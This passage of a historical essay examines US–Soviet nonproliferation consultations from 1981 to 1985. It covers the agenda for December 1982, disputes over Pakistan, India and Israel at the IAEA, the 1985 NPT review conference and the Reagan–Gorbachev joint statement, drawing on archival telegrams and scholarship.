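In practice, then, Shultz applied the condition to agreements, while the two sides kept talking. This made it easy to exempt the consultations from it. They produced nothing to sign, so Reagan could not be accused of rewarding Moscow with a treaty, and because the telegrams were secret, the consultations stayed out of the public argument. The Americans also had requests to make, such as the return of spent fuel from Libya, and would have lost the chance to make them by refusing to meet.

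Nonproliferation was one of several exceptions. The medium-range missile talks resumed in Geneva in January 1982, a month after Poland declared martial law (NZPA-Reuter, *European arms talks resume*). On 29 June the two governments opened a new negotiation on long-range weapons, according to Wrenn's 1982 briefing for Congress, *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*. Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, because American farmers wanted the sales. Sanctions mainly restricted things the Soviets wanted to buy, and most kinds of nuclear talks were exempt.

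Not everyone in the United States took it for granted that nonproliferation was worth protecting. In *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1982), Nye, a former official, examined a sceptical argument. Many of the countries most likely to acquire nuclear weapons, among them India, Pakistan and Iraq, were much closer to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Someone who saw any Soviet loss as an American gain might conclude that proliferation hurt Moscow more, and that Washington had little reason to help prevent it. The argument does not appear in any American telegram from these years, but it was respectable enough for Nye to discuss it.

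### A lapse and a repair

Nye also wrote in 1982 that American–Soviet cooperation "seems to have diminished" since Afghanistan and Reagan's arrival, especially in arms control. He called nonproliferation the oldest area of that cooperation but did not assume that the common interest would survive the tension. He was out of office and had no reason to know about secret telegrams. He had also prepared the paper for a programme of joint studies with the Soviet Union, so he had an interest in warning that the cooperation needed attention. His remark describes the general trend and does not show that a particular meeting was missed. Still, he knew the people and the subject, and he did not think the cooperation was safe.

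The record of datable contacts is patchier than later accounts suggest. Bidgood and Potter, for example, write that cooperation on nonproliferation "defined" US–Soviet relations in the mid-1970s and 1980s, and they recommend reviving mechanisms that worked despite distrust and military competition.

| Date | Contact | What the documents establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Any bilateral round | No record of one; similar positions at the review conference |
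| February 1981 | Consultations in Vienna | Took place |
| December 1981 | Hartman's approach to Gromyko | Instructions sent; delivery unknown |
| February 1982 | Discussion in Vienna | Planned; outcome unknown |
| Mid-1982 | Discussion with Morozov in Vienna | Talking points prepared; outcome unknown |
| 4 October 1982 | Shultz and Gromyko in New York | Took place; nonproliferation probably discussed |
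| 14–16 December 1982 | Full round in Washington | Proposed; outcome unknown |

If every planned meeting went ahead, consultations would have taken place in February 1981, February 1982, mid-1982 and December 1982. That still leaves a one-year gap at the start, unless there was another round in 1981 that isn't mentioned in the December telegram. At worst, no dedicated round took place between February 1981 and the end of 1982. Neither version matches Potter's account of meetings every six months, though the first comes fairly close after the gap.

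The channel is better described as having lapsed and then been revived. In December 1981 the Americans were answering a complaint that they had been silent. In October 1982 they were still writing about "arranging" consultations, and the delegations had yet to settle the date of any further meeting, so there was probably no working timetable. The channel had survived in the sense that both governments knew whom to call and neither had renounced it, but meetings did not continue automatically, and restarting them took effort.

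The consultations were less affected by linkage to other disputes. None of the telegrams makes them conditional on Afghanistan or Poland, and the one surviving Soviet complaint is that the Americans were slow. Deliberate delay could have looked much the same from Moscow, but inattention explains the timing better than punishment does. The slowness began in the first months of a new administration, before martial law in Poland, and by mid-1982 the Americans were preparing to talk even though the sanctions over Poland were still in force.

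## What the two governments discussed and where they disagreed

The draft programme that Hartman received in October 1982 is the most detailed guide to what the consultations covered. All the delegates would meet on the first morning, split into two working groups for that afternoon and the next morning, and then reconvene to sum up. The State Department wrote the draft and asked for Soviet comments, so it shows what Washington thought the two sides could usefully discuss, which may not be what the Soviets wanted.

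The written agenda named no third state. The telegram of December 1981 had raised Libya, India, Cuba, Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, but ten months later the department listed only policies, treaties, inspections and export rules. The two governments mostly agreed on these subjects. A delegate who wanted to discuss a dispute over a particular country had to raise it under one of them, as could have been done with Pakistan under export controls, or wait for a new item, which the department reserved the right to add.

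### The agenda for December 1982

Each side would begin by describing its own policy. The Americans had more to explain because Reagan had changed their policy on plutonium. Carter had discouraged reprocessing everywhere, but Reagan would accept it in friendly countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan. The Soviets wanted to reprocess fuel and build breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Kolbin, in the book edited by Orlov and Semenov, quotes Potter's view that this Soviet position was "especially at odds" with American policy in the late 1970s. The gap had narrowed by 1982 because the United States had changed its policy, more likely because of its relations with allies than because of anything Soviet diplomats said.

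The opening session would also cover the American reassessment of the IAEA, which followed the walkout over Israel, and a planned UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy. Developing countries wanted the conference to give them better access to nuclear technology. The United States did not want it to weaken export controls, and judging by American accounts of Soviet policy, neither did the Soviet Union. The last item was a convention on physical protection, which requires governments to guard nuclear material against theft while it crosses borders. It had opened for signature in 1980, but too few countries had joined for it to come into force.

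The working group on multilateral issues would start with safeguards, including the "voluntary offers". The NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, and other countries complained that they alone bore the burden, so the United States had offered to open civil plants to the IAEA. In 1982 Gromyko announced at the UN that the Soviet Union would do the same for "part of" its civil industry, according to the CIA copy of that June's telegram to Moscow. The Americans welcomed this, and in December they proposed to report on their own experience and hear how the Soviets would carry out their plan.

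The group would then review a scheme for international plutonium storage. A country with more separated plutonium than it could use immediately would deposit the surplus under IAEA control and withdraw it for a declared civil purpose. Kolbin cites the scholar Gloria Duffy on why Moscow liked a related idea, regional centres for handling nuclear fuel. Such centres would allow widespread, regulated use of plutonium, and the Soviet bloc already had a similar system, with the processing plants on Soviet territory. Moscow would therefore have had to give up little under a new international arrangement. The storage scheme was making little progress. In September 1982 the IAEA's members set aside $362,000 to study it the following year, but only as a contingency and with conditions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

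The group's remaining subject was the IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply. Buyers wanted a guarantee that suppliers would not halt deliveries for political reasons or change the terms halfway through a contract. The United States had more or less changed terms in this way with its 1978 export law. Suppliers wanted to keep the right to insist on safeguards. The Soviet Union shared that interest in principle, but it had far fewer customers who might object.

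A separate working group discussed export controls. The Zangger Committee's trigger list described some items in broad terms, so two exporters could disagree in good faith about whether it covered a particular component. The Americans wanted to clarify the list and to discuss controls on dual-use goods, which mattered more as countries learned to buy parts and assemble a plant themselves instead of ordering a complete one. Pakistan was doing this for its enrichment plant, mostly with purchases in Western Europe. Stricter rules on such goods would therefore have fallen mainly on Western companies, and Moscow could support them with little to lose.

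### Shared aims and the dispute over London

In the Reagan Library telegram of December 1981, American officials described the Soviets as "for the most part strong supporters" of restraint in nuclear supply. The Soviets had rejected Third World demands for the free transfer of nuclear technology and argued for new measures against the misuse of reprocessing. At the IAEA, they consistently backed better inspections and resisted developing countries that wanted the agency to shift effort from safeguards to spreading technology.

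The two governments even agreed on what sort of person should run the IAEA. The Soviets had wanted a director general from a neutral European country who would not give in too easily to Third World pressure. Hans Blix, a Swede, took over that month. The department plainly approved of the Soviet preference, but did not claim that the two sides had worked together to get Blix the job.

The two governments disagreed about how to tighten the export rules. Moscow wanted to reconvene the London suppliers' group, which had not met since 1978, and expand its guidelines. Washington and the other main Western suppliers refused because they expected developing countries to accuse the group of discrimination. The Americans preferred to improve the lists of controlled items and seek restraint from each supplier, particularly in sales to "areas of tension". Hartman was to tell Gromyko that the United States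 did not "now" support a formal meeting, which left open the possibility of supporting one later.

A revived London group would have caused Washington more trouble than Moscow, because developing countries already blamed the United States for most of the restrictions. Moscow's support for the group in 1978 suggests that the Soviet proposal was sincere, but Moscow also had little to lose by making it.

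The Americans could get around the problem by sending the informal paper on full-scope safeguards to the suppliers without calling a meeting.

### Libya, Cuba and India

The same telegram was less positive about countries where the two powers had competing political interests. In three cases, the Americans wanted Moscow to use its influence with a friendly country.

Libya had joined the NPT, but Washington believed it was still trying to acquire a nuclear explosive, and the Soviet Union was its main foreign nuclear supplier. Hartman was to say that the United States expected the Soviets to keep tight restrictions on their help, which suggests restrictions already existed. He was also to ask for the spent fuel from the Tajura reactor. Research reactors of this kind used highly enriched uranium, much of which remains in the spent fuel, so the longer the fuel accumulated in Libya, the more material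 the government would have if it decided to break its promises. The Americans were making the same request to countries with American-supplied fuel, so they were asking Moscow to accept a rule they followed themselves.

Cuba had not joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The United States had just ratified a protocol applying that treaty to its own territories in the region, and it wanted Moscow to get Cuba to join. The department told Hartman that the Soviets "could also put more pressure" on Cuba, but it instructed him to use softer language with Gromyko and ask the Soviets to "continue to try" to persuade the Cubans.

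On India, the department complained that Moscow had been reluctant to use political pressure to restrain work on a nuclear explosive. The complaint was fair, but Moscow had made some effort. After India's 1974 test, American diplomats at NATO reported that the Soviets had lobbied hard for India to join the NPT and had failed. Moscow then avoided public criticism. Petr Topychkanov writes in his chapter on South Asia in Orlov and Semenov that Moscow was also ready to insist on strict safeguards for its own nuclear sales to India. According to a Hungarian document that Kolbin cites, socialist governments also had a doctrinal problem. The Soviet Union had long maintained that a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon differed only in their owner's purpose, so it could not easily condemn a test that India called peaceful.

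Topychkanov concludes that the American and Soviet positions on the Indian and Pakistani programmes did not differ in general. The two governments do seem to have wanted the same outcome, but they seem to have differed in what they would give up for it. In the UN General Assembly, Pakistan regularly proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in South Asia, which India opposed. After 1977 the United States voted with Pakistan, its partner, for every one of these resolutions. The Soviet Union, India's partner, abstained until it collapsed.

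### Pakistan and the Afghan war

The United States had the same difficulty with Pakistan. In April 1979 it cut off most aid because Pakistan was importing equipment for its enrichment plant. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Pakistan became the base for the Afghan resistance and the route by which American weapons reached it. Carter offered to resume aid, but General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, dismissed the amount as "peanuts". Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years, along with F-16 fighter aircraft. Congress waived the law blocking the aid in December 1981, the same month the State Department asked Hartman to seek closer cooperation with Gromyko.

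The administration thought this was consistent with nonproliferation. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that the White House and the State Department hoped a strong relationship would dissuade Pakistan from building weapons. The reasoning was that a country with modern aircraft and a powerful friend would have less need of a bomb. The points for Hartman included a general version of this argument, that a major aim of American policy was to reduce the insecurities that led countries to develop nuclear explosives. Gromyko would almost certainly have known that Pakistan was the country whose insecurity the United States was spending the most to reduce, and that Soviet troops were a large part of the reason for that insecurity.

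The argument was reasonable, but it depended on Zia believing that he would lose the aid if he went ahead. American officials repeatedly concluded that he was breaking his word, but kept providing it. The National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* describes a debate within the administration about how hard to press him. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to cut aid if Pakistan exceeded limits on enrichment. In 1986 Adelman warned the White House that Zia "has lied to us again" and would learn that he could do so "with impunity". But Zia knew that carrying out Adelman's threat would damage the war effort in Afghanistan.

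In the mid-1980s the CIA reported that Indian leaders believed Pakistan had enough material for a bomb, and it called a pre-emptive Indian strike "a near-term possibility". The United States still gave priority to its aid to Pakistan.

Richard Kennedy, whom the State Department had chosen to lead its side in the consultations, had to manage both problems. Although he was a specialist in nonproliferation, he could not settle policy towards Pakistan on nonproliferation grounds alone. *Action Plan on Pakistan Nuclear and Security Problems*, which he later sent to the secretary of state with Richard Murphy, the official responsible for the region, covered the nuclear programme, Pakistan's security and the worries of Congress in a single proposal.

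The department expected the Soviets to bring up Pakistan, and told Hartman to reply that the United States was still trying to extend safeguards to all Pakistan's nuclear plants and was supplying it with no nuclear items. Both points were presumably true, but neither answered the Soviets' best objection, which was that Washington had given up its strongest means of pressure. British officials had doubted in 1979 whether Moscow would put nonproliferation ahead of its political interests in Pakistan, but two years later there was better reason to ask whether Washington would.

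The Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes drove each other. Moscow had influence in Delhi and Washington had influence in Islamabad, so each could have agreed to press its own friend. The telegram of December 1981 contains a complaint about Soviet policy on India and a prepared defence of American policy on Pakistan, but no proposal for such a bargain. Each government would have had to use up influence with a friend it needed against the other.

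In a 1982 estimate quoted by Kolbin, American intelligence analysts wrote that proliferation complicated American relations with nearly every country concerned, and that the Soviet Union could be expected to exploit this. Nye wrote that year that countries with a common interest do not necessarily share it equally. Moscow probably had more to fear than Washington from a Pakistani bomb, but Washington had more to lose by alienating Pakistan.

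### Israel and the IAEA

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, while Israel had not joined the treaty and refused to open some of its nuclear plants to inspectors. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid and call on Israel to accept safeguards.

Iraq then tried to expel Israel from the IAEA. The State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981) recounts how the United States spent weeks gathering the votes, mostly from Western Europe and Latin America, to deny Iraq a two-thirds majority. The United States warned that it would leave the conference and reconsider its role in the agency if Israel lost its rights. In September 1981 the members settled for ending technical assistance to Israel, worth about $145,000 the year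 before, and postponed the question of suspension for a year. American diplomats in Vienna expected a calmer atmosphere by then unless Israel became involved in new violence, but Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982.

The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) covers the morning of 24 September 1982, when the proposal to suspend Israel came up again. The Soviet speaker, Morozov, was presumably the official for whom the State Department had prepared its nonproliferation points that summer. He supported suspension and said that the agency could not stand aside when one member attacked another's peaceful nuclear installations. The American delegate, Davis, replied that the agency's statute allowed suspension only for persistent violations of its own rules, and that a single raid, however wrong, did not qualify. He added that it made no sense to exclude Israel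 from the organisation that was meant to inspect it, so the United States, like the Soviet Union, could claim to be defending safeguards.

The motion fell four votes short of two-thirds. That afternoon Iraq instead asked the conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which needed only a simple majority. The vote was tied at 40 to 40, and the president announced that the proposal had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been in the room and wanted to vote yes. The president allowed it on legal advice, and the Americans appealed his ruling and lost. After a final vote on the amended resolution, the American, British and Italian delegations walked out.

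| Date | Question | For–against–abstaining | Result | Soviet vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1982 | Suspend Israel | 43–27–16 | Failed; needed 47 | For |
| 24 September 1982 | Amend the resolution to reject Israel's credentials | 41–40–6 | Passed | For |
| 24 September 1982 | Adopt the amended resolution | 41–39–5 | Passed | For |
| 14 October 1983 | Take no action on a new challenge to Israel's credentials | 52–24–7 | Passed | Not recorded |
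| 14 October 1983 | Resolution against Israel over the raid | 49–24–17 | Passed | For |

The amendment would have failed if the Soviet Union had abstained. Less than a year earlier, the State Department had instructed Hartman to tell Gromyko that efforts to suspend Israel were politicising the IAEA and might eventually threaten its effectiveness. Gromyko may not have heard this from Hartman, but the Americans had made the point publicly and often. The Soviet Union chose to support the Arab governments whose friendship it wanted, at the risk of driving the United States out of the agency that both countries relied on for inspections.

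The United States reduced its presence at the IAEA and suspended payments while it reviewed its membership, according to a United Nations record of that autumn's General Assembly debate. The Americans put the review on the December agenda, probably to warn the Soviets against a repetition. The Soviets had good reason to want the Americans back, because the IAEA would have been a much weaker inspector without its leading Western member.

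Senator Charles Mathias said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* that by early February 1983 the State Department had concluded that the IAEA was valuable and that the United States should return. Congress had made $10 million available on the condition that the IAEA's board certify that Israel could take part fully. Israel had never lost its membership, so the certification was mostly a formality. Reagan ended the US boycott later in February.

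When Iran challenged Israel's credentials again in October 1983, the Nordic countries moved that the conference take no action, and they won easily. Kennedy, speaking for the United States, had threatened another withdrawal. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984) does not show how individual countries voted on the motion, so the Soviets may have quietly supported it. But Iraq's delegate gave a simpler explanation for the retreat. He said his government had stopped asking for Israel's expulsion only because the Americans had threatened to wreck the agency by leaving. Later that day, in a roll-call vote on the resolution against Israel, the Soviet Union again voted against the American position.

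The conference split in a similar way over South Africa. Most members wanted South Africa to accept full inspection and wanted other countries to end nuclear cooperation with it. The American delegate shared the concern about uninspected plants but opposed the resolution, arguing that the agency especially needed to keep countries with large nuclear programmes as members.

### What changed because of the talks

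The Soviet Union's voluntary offer to admit international inspectors is the best candidate for a change in Soviet conduct that the talks may have helped bring about. Moscow had refused for decades to let inspectors onto its territory. The United States had already opened civil plants to them, American officials favoured such offers as a way to widen inspections, and the two governments were in contact about safeguards. But Gromyko announced the offer at a UN session on disarmament, where it would impress countries that thought the treaty unfair, which suggests that it was aimed at much more than the State Department. In the American telegram, officials welcomed the offer but did not claim any credit for it.

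In a similar earlier case, the Soviet Union signed the Latin American protocol five months after Warnke raised it with Morokhov. In the protocol, nuclear powers promise to respect the region's ban on nuclear weapons. The American request may have helped persuade the Soviet Union, but Latin American governments had been asking it to sign for years.

The Soviets asked for tighter export controls in February 1981, and the Americans circulated their paper on full-scope safeguards the following year. Soviet pressure may have contributed to the proposal, but it also followed from the 1978 law, which already required American exporters to meet the same condition. Washington therefore had a commercial reason, independent of Soviet pressure, to want its competitors under the same rule.

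The talks may have mainly affected details that left little trace, such as the wording of an item on the trigger list or a common line before an IAEA board meeting. They may also have helped to keep Soviet export policy cautious, though a sale that Moscow decided against after talking to the Americans would be very hard to find in the records. Potter (2009) recalls warning at the time that this policy might become less prudent if economic considerations began to outweigh nonproliferation.

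The disputes over particular countries are a fairer test, because the two governments wanted different things there and any change in position would be easy to see. Cuba signed the Latin American treaty in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The last spent fuel from Tajura left for Russia in 2009. The Soviet Union kept abstaining on the South Asian zone and voting against Israel, and the United States kept arming Pakistan.

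## The talks from the crises of 1983 to the 1985 summit

Whether or not Kennedy met the Soviets in December 1982 as planned, conditions for the consultations became much worse in 1983, with the loss of the Korean airliner and the Soviet walkout from the missile talks. Anatoly Torkunov, then first secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, recalls in a preface to the book edited by Orlov and Semenov that scholars and congressional assistants he knew left their doors open when he visited, so that their secretaries could see and hear the conversation. He writes that even then the two governments could deal with each other professionally on nonproliferation, but he gives no dates or meetings.

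### The rounds that can be traced

The main State Department volume is still unreleased, so the best guide to the talks is the indexes to two other volumes from the department's Office of the Historian. These volumes cover relations with the Soviet Union from January 1983 to October 1986 and present their documents in date order, so a reader can roughly date an index entry from the documents around it. The first index lists sixteen documents on nonproliferation, running up to March 1985, and the second lists seven more from before the Geneva summit that November.

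Richard Kennedy's name is a better clue to the talks than the subject heading, because he had few other reasons to appear in papers about relations with Moscow. He appears in two documents from the spring of 1983, two from the autumn of 1984, and one from around the end of March 1985. The last also mentions Andranik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, and the two men may well have led the two delegations. Rounds of talks probably took place near these dates, but the index entries could also refer to rounds that were planned and never held.

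| Date | Place | Principals | Nonproliferation | Elsewhere in the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February or early March 1983 | Washington | Shultz, Dobrynin | On the agenda; no round identified | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" on 8 March |
| April to mid-June 1983 | Unknown | Kennedy; Soviet head unknown | Probable round, or preparation for one | Missile talks continue; Washington proposes a new grain agreement |
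| Mid-June to August 1983 | – | – | **Gap** | The two sides sign the grain agreement in August |
| Early September 1983 | Washington | State Department officials | In a policy paper; no round identified | Airliner shot down; American sanctions |
| Late October or November 1983 | Washington | State Department officials | In a policy paper; no round identified | The United States invades Grenada; Soviet walkout from the missile talks |
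| December 1983 | – | – | **Gap** | Talks on long-range weapons lapse |
| January 1984 | Stockholm | Shultz, Gromyko | Discussed by ministers | No nuclear arms talks |
| Mid-February to mid-September 1984 | – | – | **Gap** | Soviet boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics |
| Late September 1984 | New York | Shultz, Gromyko | Discussed by ministers; Kennedy mentioned | Gromyko meets Reagan |
| October 1984 | Washington | Shultz, Dobrynin | Discussed; Kennedy in a related memorandum; probable preparation for a round | American election campaign |
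| November and December 1984 | – | – | **Gap** | The two sides agree that Shultz and Gromyko will meet in Geneva |
| January 1985 | Geneva | Shultz, Gromyko | Discussed by ministers | Agreement on new arms talks |
| Late March or early April 1985 | Unknown | Kennedy, Petrosyants | Probable round, or preparation for one | A Soviet sentry kills an American officer in East Germany |
| May and July 1985 | Vienna, then Helsinki | Shultz with Gromyko, then with Eduard Shevardnadze | Discussed by ministers | Shevardnadze replaces Gromyko |
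| October and November 1985 | New York, Moscow, Geneva | Shultz, Shevardnadze | Text for the summit | First meeting of Reagan and Gorbachev |

The table therefore contains no round for which the date, place and both delegation heads are confirmed. Its gaps reflect missing evidence, so some meetings may be absent from it. The indexes are also incomplete. For example, Shevardnadze spoke to Shultz about nonproliferation in October 1985, but the index does not list their conversation under that heading.

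### What Shultz told Reagan

Shultz began regular conversations with Dobrynin early in 1983. His reports on two of them, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Diplomatic* folder on the Soviet Union, show which nuclear issues the two men thought most worth discussing. On 28 March they talked about Reagan's speech on missile defence, the medium-range missiles and nuclear testing. On 7 April Shultz brought Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and they covered what Shultz called the full range of the agenda in about seventy minutes. Neither report mentions the nonproliferation consultations.

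Officials had probably prepared something on nonproliferation for the April meeting. One document that the Office of the Historian lists under that subject dates from about then and shares several less common topics with Shultz's report, including the fisheries agreement. Shultz may have skipped the subject, or he may have raised it and thought it too minor to report to the president.

They spent more time on testing. The United States had signed two treaties in the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions but had not ratified either, and it now wanted better ways to verify them. Dobrynin replied that Washington should first ratify the treaties as they stood, and proposed restarting negotiations on a complete test ban in April or May. Shultz told Reagan that this was "obviously a propaganda ploy". At the April meeting he told Dobrynin that the Soviets wanted to run before they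 could walk.

This disagreement affected nonproliferation more than either man's remarks suggest. Many members of the NPT saw a test ban as the clearest evidence that the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain, and they had already fought over it at the 1980 review conference. The two governments could consult amicably on safeguards and still be on opposite sides of the main dispute at the next conference.

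### September 1983

After the airliner was lost, Washington cancelled several smaller negotiations but kept the missile talks going.

Under nonproliferation, the Office of the Historian's index lists a State Department paper that comes between Reagan's sanctions directive of 5 September and Shultz's meeting with Gromyko in Madrid on 8 September. The paper evidently covered the whole US–Soviet relationship, since the index also lists it under Jewish emigration, the Middle East and conventional forces in Europe. American officials were therefore still treating nonproliferation as a current subject in the week they were choosing what to cancel. None of the documents on the Madrid meeting is listed under nonproliferation, which is unsurprising because Shultz went there mainly to confront Gromyko over the airliner.

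Another State Department paper covered the subject after the invasion of Grenada in late October. At about the same time, the White House staff agreed to let Soviet delegates come to Washington for technical talks on Antarctica, according to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder. There was evidently no general ban on visits by Soviet specialists.

The two sides may not have had a consultation scheduled for that September. If Kennedy met the Soviets in the spring or early summer, a six-month schedule would have put the next round around the end of the year. The airliner crisis would then have fallen between rounds, and the worst of the public anger would have passed before anyone had to issue an invitation. That timing would have been partly luck, and the consultations might have fared worse if a Soviet delegation had been due in Washington on 5 September.

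The autumn of 1983 is therefore a weaker test of the channel than it first appears. The surviving evidence suggests that Washington did not make the consultations conditional on Soviet behaviour over the airliner, but it does not show that a round took place on time or that either government had to resist demands to cancel one.

### After the walkout

The Soviet walkout in November was potentially more dangerous for the consultations because Moscow was now the side refusing to meet. In December, Shultz said in Bonn that he was ready for "any constructive dialogue" and to meet Gromyko in Stockholm in January, according to the Press' *'I'm ready to meet Gromyko'* (1983).

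The ministers met there in January 1984, eight weeks after the walkout. The Office of the Historian lists both documents on their conversation under nonproliferation, along with a State Department memorandum from the following weeks. If the next round of talks was due around the end of 1983, the ministers were probably discussing it close to when it was due. The round may have been a month or two late, but the index lists no round in 1984 that either side postponed, moved or cancelled.

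The index lists nothing on the subject for seven months after the middle of February. The two governments had plenty of correspondence in that period, much of it about space weapons, so a shortage of documents alone does not explain the gap. The consultations may have been running smoothly at a lower level, giving ministers no reason to discuss them, or they may equally have stopped.

The next sign of the consultations is in the record of Shultz's meeting with Gromyko in New York on 26 September 1984. The index links that record to nonproliferation, the IAEA and Kennedy, a combination that points to the consultations. Shultz told Reagan in *Telegram From Secretary of State Shultz to the White House* that he had opened the meeting by reviewing "modest progress" on bilateral issues since Stockholm. Kennedy's work could easily have been one of his examples. It can hardly have come up under the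 agenda item on bilateral cooperation, because the two men ran out of time before reaching it.

Gromyko said that relations were at their lowest since the two countries established diplomatic ties in 1933, and he refused to discuss human rights. According to Shultz, Gromyko effectively dismissed the modest steps Shultz had listed. Shultz did not mention nonproliferation in this report either.

The two men discussed the subject again on 29 September. In October Richard Burt, the State Department official responsible for Europe, mentioned Kennedy in a memorandum shortly before Shultz discussed nonproliferation with Dobrynin. This looks like preparation for a round of talks later in the autumn.

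These entries are the best available evidence that the channel was more protected than the arms talks. The ministers' discussion of nonproliferation proves little by itself, because in the same conversations they discussed missiles while their missile negotiators were not meeting. But the mention of Kennedy suggests that a working-level official had something to do on nonproliferation. A record of him meeting a Soviet delegation in 1984 would settle whether the channel was more protected.

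Shultz and Gromyko discussed nonproliferation again in January 1985, in two of the four sessions at which they agreed to resume arms talks. A document from that spring, dated within days of a Soviet sentry's killing of Major Arthur Nicholson in East Germany, mentions both Kennedy and Petrosyants. The arms talks had restarted by then, so a nonproliferation round that spring would be weaker evidence that these talks were specially protected than a round in 1984.

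### The Soviet agreement with the IAEA

Meanwhile the Soviet Union carried out the offer Gromyko had made at the United Nations in 1982. On 21 February 1985 it signed an agreement with the IAEA to put some civil nuclear plants under safeguards, which came into force on 10 June. The United States, Britain and France already had similar arrangements.

Under the agreement, Moscow gave the IAEA a list of power and research reactors, and the agency chose which of them to inspect. Moscow could remove a plant from the list. Inspectors therefore could not learn much about the Soviet weapons programme, and nobody expected them to. But the agreement slightly reduced the inequality that non-nuclear countries complained of, and it ended the long Soviet refusal to admit inspectors.

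If the two sides discussed the offer in December 1982, as Washington had proposed, the talks may have helped Soviet officials with the practical details. But Moscow had already made the offer by then, and it had another reason to finish the work by the summer of 1985, because the third NPT review conference was due to open on 27 August and the treaty's members would want to know what the nuclear powers had done for them.

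### The 1985 review conference

The conference lasted until 21 September. The previous conference had ended without a declaration, and a second failure would have been awkward for both superpowers because the treaty's members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. In his chapter of the book edited by Orlov and Semenov, Kolbin includes the review conferences among the places where the two governments cooperated closely, but he does not describe what their delegations did in 1985.

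Their positions on testing had moved further apart that summer. On 29 July Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests for five months from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The American embassy in Moscow considered this a "public relations effort". Washington had responded to Soviet pressure over testing by inviting Soviet experts to come and measure an American nuclear explosion. On 30 July the State Department sent guidance to all its embassies saying that a complete test ban remained a long-term objective, but it gave priority to verifiable cuts in nuclear weapons. The guidance is in the Reagan Library folder on Soviet nuclear matters.

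At the Geneva conference, Mexico and other non-aligned countries pressed for a test ban and were prepared to call a vote, which the United States would very probably have lost. The Soviet Union could have voted with the majority and benefited from the American defeat, but the conference would then have lost its best chance of an agreed declaration. The delegates avoided a vote by recording the disagreement in the declaration.

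The relevant passage of the Final Declaration has three parts:

- The conference, "except for certain States", deeply regretted that there was no test-ban treaty. It called on the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to resume their negotiations in 1985.
- The declaration noted that certain states, while committed to an effectively verifiable test ban, gave the highest priority to deep and verifiable reductions in existing nuclear weapons.
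- It also noted a Soviet statement that Moscow was ready to begin negotiations immediately.

The unnamed states were the United States and Britain, and the second part closely followed the American position of that July. The United States accepted a declaration in which almost everyone else criticised its policy on testing, and in return it did not have to change the policy or agree with the criticism. The Soviet Union got credit for its willingness to negotiate, but gave up the chance of a vote that would have isolated the Americans. Both governments also accepted a finding that the nuclear powers had not yet achieved the treaty's disarmament aims.

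The US and Soviet governments had less to concede on safeguards and exports, because the declaration supported the IAEA and encouraged suppliers to move towards requiring full-scope safeguards, which both governments already wanted. The last serious dispute was between Iran and Iraq, over Iraqi attacks on the unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr.

Much of this agreement can be explained without the consultations. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, the wording on testing allowed each to keep its policy, and Mexico and its partners had to accept something weaker than they had asked for. The consultations may also have helped, because officials who had discussed the conference beforehand would have known which phrases the other side could accept and had less reason to suspect a trap when a draft appeared late at night. The strongest evidence of cooperation is that the Soviet Union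 did not insist on a vote it could have won, even though it had started a testing moratorium a few weeks earlier and was publicising it around the world.

### The summit statement

In late October, a month after the conference, Shevardnadze met Shultz in New York to prepare for the Geneva summit. He complained about American policy on missile defence, radars, testing and European security. On nonproliferation, however, he said representatives of the two countries had already prepared a draft text for Reagan and Gorbachev. There were "no great differences", according to the State Department record, and he proposed that he and Shultz treat the text as agreed.

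He then turned immediately to the testing moratorium and argued that the American refusal to join it was illogical, but he did not make the nonproliferation text depend on an American answer. This is unusually clear evidence against linkage, because it comes from the Soviet side and he had an obvious opportunity to connect the two. Later in the meeting he also used nonproliferation as a model. He asked why the two countries, having done much of the work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, could not do something similar for chemical weapons.

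Reagan and Gorbachev included a passage on nonproliferation in their joint statement of 21 November. They reaffirmed their commitment to the NPT and said they wanted to strengthen it, partly by "enlarging its membership". They noted with satisfaction the "overall positive results" of the review conference and repeated their obligation under the treaty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They also promised to support the IAEA's safeguards and its work on peaceful nuclear energy. The passage does not mention a test ban.

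The statement's last sentence endorses "the practice of regular" consultations and states the intention to continue them. It gives no interval between meetings, so it supports Potter's account of a standing practice but not his claim that the talks took place every six months. Kolbin calls the talks "high-level ad hoc consultations". Both descriptions could be right if officials met often but arranged each round separately, as they had in 1982.

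Officials who wanted to arrange the next round could now point to the sentence as a public commitment by both leaders, though it did not oblige either government to meet on any particular date. Until then, the consultations had depended mainly on diplomats and specialists, and ministers had given them little attention.

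## How the protection from politics ended, 1986 to 2026

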